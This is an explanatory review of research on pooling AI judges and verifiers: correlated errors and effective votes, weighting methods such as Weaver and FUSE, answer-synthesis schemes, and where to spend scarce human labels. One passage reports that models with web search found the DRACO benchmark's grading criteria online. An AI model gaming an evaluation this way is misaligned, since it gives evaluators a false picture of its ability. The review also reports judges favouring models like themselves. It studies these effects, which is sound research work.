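The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which studied nine models acting as judges. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge reads two observations and chooses which of two explanations better accounts for what happened in between. 100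 people had labelled each of these items, and Kohli treated their most common choice as correct. The judges also chose the better of two chatbot answers for 1,000 items from RewardBench, which has its own answer key.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
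| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The bottom row comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own pattern of errors but errs independently of the others. For the three datasets with human labels, Kohli estimated these patterns separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, to account for differences in difficulty. The real panel scored 7 to 22 points below the simulated one. The real panel beat the best judge only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000.

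On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on about 99.98%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent, and on 29 of those they all chose the same wrong label. So an expert who skipped the unanimous items to save labels would miss an error in about one of every eleven items skipped.

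Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the judges' outputs more random left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy.

Kohli also tried other ways of weighting the judges. Dawid and Skene's method and weights based on measured accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the independent prediction. A third method, which gives less weight to judges that duplicate others, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

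Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges, not the voting rule, but the table only partly supports this. Following the best judge is a weighted vote with all the weight on one judge, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Weights proportional to accuracy could hardly have achieved this on any dataset where the judges were similarly accurate. On MNLI, for example, their accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so such weights are nearly equal. Better weights existed on three of the four tests, but finding them required labels.

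### Earlier and later panels

Kohli's results seem to contradict *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which made an influential case for panels. In that paper, three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) checked whether answers matched a reference answer. The panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did on all three question sets used for this comparison, at less than a seventh of the cost.

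But GPT-4 was the weakest of the four models on two of those sets, apparently because it reasoned too much about a simple matching task. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with people on one set from 0.63 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel narrowly beat the best single model on two sets (0.763 to 0.749 and 0.906 to 0.902) and lost to it on one (0.867 to 0.873). The two studies therefore broadly agree that a panel does better than a badly chosen judge and usually comes close to the best one, though on SNLI it fell well short.

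Newer and larger panels have not raised the count. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on Kohli's three human-labelled datasets and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The number depends somewhat on the target. When the target was the full spread of human labels, not just the most common one, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

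### The same mistakes on other tasks

Exam questions can show whether models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the published answers of more than 350 models. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

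Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. Shared mistakes affect grading because a model judge that relies on its own answer will accept any wrong answer it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company.

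Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a more careful measure. Raw agreement makes accurate models look alike simply because they are both usually right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns, averaged over all questions. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their wrong answers evenly. If both models give the right answer an average probability of 70% on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2/3 = 0.52$. An observed agreement of 0.70 would then give a CAPA of 0.38, where zero means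 the models are no more alike than independent ones.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. In a separate experiment, nine judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the scored models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

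Shared errors also appear when models give scores. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. All three models erred in the same direction, too high or too low, on 63.4% of assignments, compared with 18.8% if their errors had been independent. After the researchers controlled for the human mark, the correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.78. At that level, the formula gives three models about 1.2 effective votes.

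The models squeezed their marks towards the low 60s, so a 10-point difference between two assignments shrank to 2.5 to 3 points. Averaging the three sets of marks could not undo this, and the average was no better than the best single model at any of the universities. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they agreed with human markers least, so high agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

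These correlations probably overstate the shared error, because each assignment had only one official human mark. If that mark is too low, three models that judge the work correctly will all appear to have marked it too high. In earlier studies of similar marking, correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93.

### Likely causes

One likely cause is shared training data. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so every model can learn the same common misconception from it. Outsiders can't easily measure the overlap, because companies keep most of their training data secret.

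Shared training methods probably also contribute. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions, which suggests that this training makes models more alike. They also found preliminary evidence that switching from the usual transformer architecture to an alternative called Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

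Developers also train models on text written by other models, which can pass on mistakes directly. This might explain why some models with no known connection make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A match that close is hard to explain without a common origin, but the match alone doesn't show what that origin was.

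Some questions mislead almost every model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong, sometimes with the same answer.

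Test questions can also make models' errors look more alike. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people, so even models with nothing in common would choose the same wrong option more often than random guessing predicts. An error in the answer key also makes every good model appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, faulty questions will make up a growing share of their remaining errors, which could account for part of the rising similarity that Goel and colleagues observed. They found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend, but this result doesn't rule out faulty answer keys.

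### How far the pessimistic reading holds

A panel can still be useful when labels are scarce, because finding the best single model takes labels, and 50 may be too few. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so someone without labels who picked a judge at random could expect to do 4.5 points worse than the panel.

Corsi and colleagues describe averaging as insurance. GPT did best at Cambridge, Claude did best on most measures at Manchester Metropolitan, and Gemini had the smallest average error at Nottingham. The average of the three models was close to the best model at each university.

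The human majority is also an imperfect standard. Of the 51 MNLI items on which all nine judges were wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators chose the label counted as correct. On average, 35% of annotators agreed with the panel, so some of these shared errors are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

Ambiguity explains only part of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still counted for only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which lowered the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06. If ambiguity had been the main cause, the shuffled errors would have stayed almost as correlated as the real ones. This test can't rule out that the judges' errors are correlated because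 some items are clear to people but hard for all models.

The effective number of votes also doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. For example, if three models are each wrong on half of all two-option questions, and no pair's errors are correlated, the formula counts them as three votes. If their errors are fully independent, the majority is right 50% of the time. But if all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, and exactly one is wrong on each of the others, the majority is right 75% of the time, even though every pair is still uncorrelated.

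Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails at once. No rule that picks one of the models' answers can succeed on a question they all get wrong. In a test of 67 models on 330 maths problems, every model failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote could score above 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would fail on only 2.3%.

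A pool with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel did better than every individual judge. Weighting can also help when the models differ widely in ability. It did for the nine small models that Rozza and colleagues tested, even though those models shared more mistakes than chance would produce.

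### Making a pool more diverse

Choosing models from different developers, as is usually advised, helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was much smaller, with averages of about 0.44 and 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

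Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee many fewer shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether the model treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

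Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the formula at the start of this section, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Replacing a good model with a worse but less correlated one can therefore increase the number of mistakes that no model catches.

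Running one model many times is a poor substitute for using varied models, since every run shares the model's misconceptions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement among repeated runs alone is not a reliable sign of correctness. In Chen's tests, a varied pool of models did better than repeated runs of one model when the models were similar in quality.

Choosing models by the errors they make looks more promising. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced one or two of them. The swaps that increased diversity most raised it by 25% to 56% on one measure, and they also raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy and their replacements between 15th and 32nd, so the benefit came from removing strong judges that duplicated one another. But the panels were chosen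 and tested on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. The method also needs human labels to identify redundant judges.

Researchers can find one kind of shared mistake without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share a mistake. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

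Adding people may bring in more independent judgement than adding models, as Shi and colleagues' comparison of human and model errors suggested. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three human-labelled datasets, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate may be too high, because Kohli simulated the annotators from the same labels that define the correct answer.

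## How can work that cannot be put to a vote be combined?

If the 1,000 questions ask for essays, programs or research reports, each question usually gets five different texts with one vote each, so neither majority nor weighted voting helps. An aggregator can still *select* one of the outputs, using scores from judges or verifiers, or *synthesise* a new one by having a model read all the outputs and write its own.

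Selection works only if the pool contains a good output and the aggregator recognises it. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure how far apart these two conditions are. *Pass@N* is the share of tasks on which at least one of N outputs is correct, and the *success rate* is the share on which the selected output is correct. The *generation-verification gap* is

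$$\text{gap} = \text{Pass@}N - \text{success rate}.$$

The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answer every question in four test sets 100 times. On average, its first answer was right on 68.4% of questions, and at least one of the 100 was right on 91.9%. The answer that a leading reward model scored highest was right on only 72.7%. On about one question in five, the reward model gave its highest score to a wrong answer even though at least one of the 100 was correct.

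### Averaging verifiers and weighting them

Using more verifiers seems an obvious remedy, and the simplest way to combine them is to average their scores. This gives the worst verifiers as much weight as the best, which is a problem because verifiers vary in quality even more than the models they grade. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 open-weight reward models and judges, whose individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

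Averaging scores can even give the worst verifiers more influence, because verifiers use their scales differently. Suppose a careful verifier gives a sound essay 0.7 and a flawed one 0.6, while an erratic verifier gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The sound essay averages 0.45 and the flawed one 0.75. The erratic verifier's scores determine the outcome because they are further apart.

With plenty of labels, one can fit better weights. Weights that used the correct answer to every question beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. When the researchers fitted the weights on only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Their method, *Weaver*, therefore estimates the verifiers' accuracies from how they agree with one another, and uses the few labels for something easier to estimate.

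Weaver turns every score into a yes or no and discards verifiers that look uninformative. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct. Let $h_i$ be the chance that verifier $i$ accepts a correct output (its *hit rate*) and $f_i$ the chance that it accepts an incorrect one (its *false-alarm rate*). If two verifiers err independently, they both accept an output with probability

$$P(\text{both accept}) = c\,h_ih_j + (1-c)\,f_if_j.$$

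For example, if half the outputs are correct, and each verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the others, both will accept 36.5% of outputs. Each verifier accepts 55% of outputs overall, so if they chose at random, both would accept about 30%. Weaver searches for the hit and false-alarm rates that best reproduce the share of outputs both verifiers accept, across all pairs at once. It needs labels only for $c$, and correct answers to 1% of the questions, often five to ten questions, are enough.

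Each yes from a verifier in the example multiplies the odds that an output is correct by $0.8/0.3$, or about 2.7, and each no multiplies them by $0.2/0.7$, or about 0.29. Weaver selects the output with the highest resulting probability.

On the four test sets, Weaver was right on 87.7% of questions on average, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote and 69.1% for a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models. With Weaver, a cheap model given 100 attempts did slightly better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini given one attempt (86.7%). Running the verifiers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation per question from 35 to 1 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). But the small model was trained and tested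 on questions from the same set, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

### Weighting verifiers without any labels

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, remove the remaining labels. Their method builds on a 2015 algorithm by Ariel Jaffe, Boaz Nadler and Yuval Kluger, which estimates hit and false-alarm rates from the verdicts alone. Used directly, the algorithm selected worse answers than a plain average in seven of ten tests, probably because it assumes that verifiers err independently. FUSE tries to make the verdicts fit that assumption better before relying on it:

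1. **Turn scores into yes or no.** Each verifier gets its own threshold, and FUSE looks for the set of thresholds that makes the verdicts look least dependent on one another.
2. **Estimate each verifier's hit and false-alarm rates.** The same calculation also estimates the share of correct outputs, which Weaver takes from labels.
3. **Build provisional labels.** For every group of three verifiers, FUSE computes the probability that an output is correct given their three verdicts. It then averages this probability over all the groups. With 33 verifiers there are 5,456 groups.
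4. **Fit the final weights.** FUSE goes back to the original scores and finds the weights whose verdicts best match the provisional labels. It selects the output that these weights rate as most likely to be correct.

Measuring dependence without labels is the least obvious part. Take the covariance of two verifiers' verdicts, and a three-way version of it (the average product of three verifiers' deviations from their own averages). If every three verifiers err independently, the ratio

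$$\frac{\text{three-way covariance of } j, k, l}{\text{covariance of } j, k}$$

depends only on verifier $l$, whichever pair $j$ and $k$ one chooses. FUSE measures how much the ratio varies from pair to pair and picks thresholds that keep the variation small. A large variation proves that the verifiers are dependent, but a small one doesn't prove that they are independent.

Working in groups of three also limits the damage from shared mistakes. Multiplying the evidence from all 33 verifiers would count a shared mistake once for every verifier that made it. The method still assumes that most verifiers beat chance, which rules out the reversed solution.

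Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on the data from the Weaver experiments and on two harder sets of questions. One was a 649-question sample from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, and the other was 123 modified versions of problems that countries had proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the results below, Weaver and the regression (which fits the verifiers' weights directly to labels) were given the correct answers to 5% of the questions.

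| Questions and model answering | Random answer | Majority vote | Plain average | Weaver | Regression | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science (GPQA), Llama 70B | 42.9% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| Graduate science (GPQA), Llama 8B | 28.3% | 30.5% | 37.8% | 47.1% | 35.9% | 40.5% |
| Competition maths, Llama 70B | 78.0% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| Competition maths, Llama 8B | 49.9% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 88.0% | 83.9% |
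| Exams (MMLU Pro), Llama 70B | 69.9% | 74.4% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Exams (MMLU Pro), Llama 8B | 46.6% | 56.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 65.2% | 69.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | – | 51.4% | 51.2% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Olympiad problems, Qwen3-30B | 53.3% | 57.7% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 60.2% | 63.8% |

On all ten tests that used the Weaver data (six of them are in the table), FUSE beat the majority vote by at least 10 points and the plain average by 0.4 to 8.7 points. On the Olympiad problems, it only tied with the plain average. The nine verifiers there were about equally good and nearly independent, and equal weights are close to the best possible under those conditions.

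Methods that used labels often did better than FUSE. Weaver beat it on five of the ten tests, and the regression beat it on four, including both maths tests. But using labels can also make results worse. One test mixed questions from five sets, and all its labels came from the science questions. With the smaller Llama model answering, Weaver scored 58.4% on this test, below the plain average (64.2%) and FUSE (65.2%).

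The plain average also does much better in Lee and colleagues' tests than in the Weaver paper. The Weaver paper's four test sets appear to match four of theirs, since single answers score the same on all four and majority-vote scores differ only on maths, by 0.6 points. On those four sets, Lee and colleagues' plain average scored 83.0%, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 69.1% for their average of ten reward models. Weaver's lead over a plain average therefore shrinks from almost 19 points to about 3. Most of the original lead seems to have come from averaging a poor set of verifiers, and much less from the weights.

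None of these methods can do much when the verifiers themselves perform poorly, as results on Humanity's Last Exam show. Lee and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini had answered correctly at least once in 50 attempts, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100%. FUSE scored 2.2 points higher than a random choice, out of a possible gain of 47.9. With 649 questions, part of that gain could easily be luck.

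Pass@N can also exaggerate the gap. In 100 attempts at each science question, the smaller Llama model answered 95.2% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 81.0% for the larger model. The smaller model scored higher because it guesses more widely, not because it is better at science. Each question has four options, so 100 scattered guesses will nearly always include the right one.

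These tests all use questions with definite answers, so they don't show how well either method selects essays. Both methods could take scores for essays as input, but someone would have to define "correct", for example as "good enough to publish". Labelling would also take far more work. In the regression's maths test, the right answers to 25 problems were enough to produce 2,500 labels, but someone would have to read 2,500 essays to produce as many.

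### Weighting judges that compare outputs in pairs

Judges often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to give each a score. The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives every competitor a quality score $s$ and assumes that larger differences in quality produce more lopsided results. It treats all judges alike. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge $k$ a number $\gamma_k$ for how sharply it distinguishes good from bad:

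$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

If two models differ in quality by 1, a judge with $\gamma=3$ prefers the better one 95% of the time, a judge with $\gamma=1$ does so 73% of the time, and a judge with $\gamma=0.05$ does little better than chance. The method finds the quality scores and values of $\gamma$ that make the observed comparisons most likely. It uses no human labels and gives unreliable judges little influence.

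Ignoring differences between judges can cause more trouble as data accumulates. In simulations, a standard Bradley-Terry ranking became more precise with more comparisons but stayed biased, so its 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less and less often. The judge-aware model's intervals still contained them about 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also had ten AI judges rank 20 older chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude-v1, and compared the results with a ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.9955 with the judge-aware model and 0.9699 without it. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 20 would give the higher figure. The researchers also note that the judge-aware model ranks GPT-4 first, while the unweighted ranking puts it third. However, GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 is only 0.003, and each score is uncertain by about 0.2.

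Some of the other evidence is circular. In a test with six weak judges and two strong ones, the judge-aware ranking agreed better with a reference ranking (0.92 compared with 0.83), but the reference came from the same method applied to more data. The model also assumes that judges err independently. If most of them preferred longer answers, the learned ranking would favour long-winded models, and the judges with the strongest preference for length would appear the most discerning. The researchers note that $\gamma$ measures how sharply a judge follows the learned ranking, which may differ from the correct one.

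The method ranks models, but an aggregator has to choose among five essays. The same formula would also work for ranking essays, although five essays give only ten pairs per question, so estimating the judges' reliability would require comparisons on many questions. The method may be more useful for finding the strongest model in a pool without labels, which matters a good deal for synthesis.

### Writing a new answer from several drafts

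Synthesis can produce a good report even when every draft is flawed. If one draft has the right figures and another the right legal analysis, a model that reads both can write a report with both. It can also drop a correct point, or hide a contradiction between drafts that should have been a warning. Synthesis also makes scarce human labels less informative. When an expert marks a synthesised essay as wrong, it is unclear whether the error came from a draft or from the model that combined them, whereas a selected essay was written by a single model.

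LLM-Blender (Dongfu Jiang, Xiang Ren and Bill Yuchen Lin, 2023) used both approaches. One trained model ranked the candidate answers by comparing them in pairs, and a second merged the highest-ranked ones into a new answer. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that got good results with no training. Several models each answer a question, then each reads all the answers and writes a new one. This can repeat for several rounds, called layers, and in the last round a single model writes the final answer. The prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect, and an instruction to write a refined answer instead of copying one.

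With six open-weight models and three layers, this method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o alone. AlpacaEval has a GPT-4 model compare answers to 805 instructions with reference answers, and corrects for that model's preference for longer answers. The score was much lower when the final model had to pick one of the drafts instead of combining them. A model that writes good drafts is not necessarily good at combining them. WizardLM was the best source of drafts, but scored 52.9% as the final writer, compared with 61.3% for Qwen1.5-110B.

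The paper also argued that the drafts should come from different models. With two layers, six different models scored 61.3%, while six drafts from one model scored 56.7%. But *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It took all six drafts from WizardLM, the strongest of the same six models, and kept Qwen1.5-110B as the final writer. This scored 65.7%, while drafts from the six different models scored 59.1%.

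The two results are compatible, because the 2024 paper seems to have resampled a mediocre model. The paper also lists how well each of the six models did as the source of drafts. Qwen1.5-110B scored the same 56.7%, and WizardLM scored 63.8%, above the mixture's 61.3%. The other five models scored below the mixture, and the average for all six was 57.4%. Mixing therefore did worse than resampling the best model but better than resampling one chosen at random, so it was still the better choice for someone with no labels and no other way to identify the best model.

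Li and colleagues ran over 200 further experiments and found that the final answer improves with both the quality and the variety of the drafts, but is more sensitive to quality. Adding different models usually brings in weaker ones. In one experiment they tried 13 mixtures of three small specialist models, one each for general knowledge, code and maths. Resampling the right specialist for each subject beat every mixture, by 0.1 points on general knowledge, 3.8 on code and 0.8 on maths. When the questions came from all three subjects at once, two of the mixtures beat resampling a single model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

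A weak model can combine good drafts into a worse answer. The maths specialist alone was right on 69.6% of problems. Accuracy fell to 68.4% when the general model combined the specialist's answers, but was 69.8% when the specialist combined them itself.

### Fusing models on 100 research tasks

More recent tests of synthesis use long research reports. In 2026 OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one interface, launched a paid service called Fusion. Several models research a question separately, each with web search. A judge model then lists where their reports agree, where they contradict each other, what appears in only one report and what is missing from all of them. A final model writes the answer from that analysis.

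The company tested Fusion on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from Perplexity in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each task has about 39 weighted criteria. Most concern factual accuracy and coverage, and some subtract points for errors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every report three times against these criteria. Thomas published one set of results in May, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (2026), and a new set in June, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. Below, "Opus" means Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the May results and 4.8 for the June results.

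| Model or panel | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | – | 69.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.9% | 68.3% |
| Opus and GPT-5.5 | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| Opus and Opus | – | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Fable 5 alone | – | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| Opus alone | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 40.6% | 60.3% |
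| Kimi K2.6 alone | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 43.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 42.0% | 43.1% |

Every panel beat all of its own members. In June, the best panel scored 3.7 points more than Claude Fable 5, the strongest single model tested. (Fable's safety filters blocked seven tasks, so its results cover only 93.)

In May, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel of Opus and GPT-5.5 left the total score almost unchanged. Scores rose by 2.4 points on academic questions and fell by 2.7 on general knowledge. In June, the third model added 0.7 points. With only 100 tasks and no published margins of error, both results are consistent with no effect or a small effect in either direction. Gemini was by far the weakest of the three on its own, so the lack of a clear gain fits what Li and colleagues found about quality.

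Fusing Opus with a second run of itself raised its score from 58.8% to 65.5%. Replacing the second run with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1 points, so Opus alone achieved about three quarters of the two-model panel's gain. Some of that may have come from more tool use rather than from synthesis. Each run had a fixed budget for searches and other tool use, and Thomas suggests that Opus would have scored higher with a larger one. Two runs get twice the budget, so a fairer comparison would have given a single run the same total.

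The two sets of results also differ in ways that are hard to explain. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20 points higher in June than in May, and Kimi K2.6 scored 26 points higher. The panel of cheap models beat its best member by almost 22 points in May but by only 4 in June. Part of the difference may come from models finding DRACO's grading criteria online. The June post reports that models with web search had been doing this, and that the company blocked those pages before producing the June results. The May post mentions no such block.

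The company was testing a product that it sells, and an AI graded the results. According to Thomas, switching to a different AI judge changes DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the order of the systems stays about the same. The criteria also suit synthesis well, because a report that gathers facts from several drafts will usually meet more criteria. These tests don't show whether a person with a decision to make would prefer the fused report.

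Neither of two later tests is an independent replication. TrustedRouter's *Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion* (2026) reports 70.6% for its own version of a frontier panel with Opus as the final writer. TrustedRouter was promoting its own service, and it took its comparison scores from OpenRouter's published results.

*Agentic Routing* (2026), a report from the company TokenRhythm, gives its own single-model comparisons on the same 100 tasks. A panel of four cheaper models scored 60.8%, compared with 59.8% for Fable 5, at less than a third of the cost. None of the four scored above 50.3% alone, so the panel beat its best member by about 10 points. This supports the claim that synthesis helps with research reports. But TokenRhythm sells a product based on its method, and it picked this panel by hand. When its software chose the panel for each task, the score was between 59.2%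 and 60.3%, about the same as Fable 5's.

The panel was also slower, taking about nine minutes on a typical task, compared with three for Fable, and more than 51 minutes on the slowest 5% of tasks. On PinchBench, a set of shorter practical tasks where single models already score about 94%, a panel took four times as long as Claude Opus 4.8 and got the same score.

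## Where should the few human labels go?

Weights, verifiers and judges all improve with some human labels, so it matters which outputs people label. In the running example, the expert can check 50 of the 1,000 questions. If a model gets 40 of those 50 right, its measured accuracy $\hat{p}$ is 80%, and the 95% interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}} \approx 0.11,$$

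or 11 percentage points, in each direction. The true accuracy could easily be 70% or 90%. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

Comparing two models takes even more labels. Suppose one model is right on 80% of two-option questions and another on 75%. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the expert would need to grade about 1,100 answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

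### Labelling the questions that separate the models

Grading two models on the same questions helps, because neither can get an easier sample by luck. Labeling only the questions on which they disagree helps much more, because labels on the other questions can't show which model is better. Suppose both models are right on 70% of questions, only the better one on 10%, only the weaker one on 5%, and neither on 15%. They disagree on the 15% of questions that only one of them gets right, and the better model is right on two thirds of those.

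| Questions the expert labels | Total labels needed for an 80% chance of detection | Chance that 50 labels favour the better model |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random sample for each model | 2,200 | 66% |
| One random sample for both models | 450 | 82% |
| Only questions on which the models differ | 70 | 99% |

Shared mistakes do a lot of damage to voting, but they reduce the number of labels needed to tell which of the two models is better. If the models erred independently, they would differ on 35% of questions, and the better one would be right on only 57% of those. Detecting the difference would then take about 380 labels instead of 70.

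Labeling only the items where two models disagree shows how much they differ in accuracy, but not how accurate either one is. When there are more than two possible answers, some of these labels don't help determine which model is better, because the models can disagree and both be wrong.

Labelling where models disagree dates from 1992, when Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed *query by committee*. They wanted to train a model with fewer labels, so they kept several candidate models that fitted the existing labels and asked for a new label where the candidates disagreed. *Active model selection* uses labels in a similar way to choose among models that are already trained.

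With five models there are ten pairs to compare, and a question that separates one pair may not separate another. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, handle this with a method called CODA, which builds on Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices:

1. Add up the models' predicted probabilities to get a provisional answer for every item. Compare each model with these answers to get a first estimate of its confusion matrix.
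2. From the uncertainty in these matrices, compute the probability that each model is the most accurate.
3. For every unlabelled item, work out how much each possible label would change those probabilities, and pick the item with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.
4. Get a human label for that item, update the matrices, and return to step 2.

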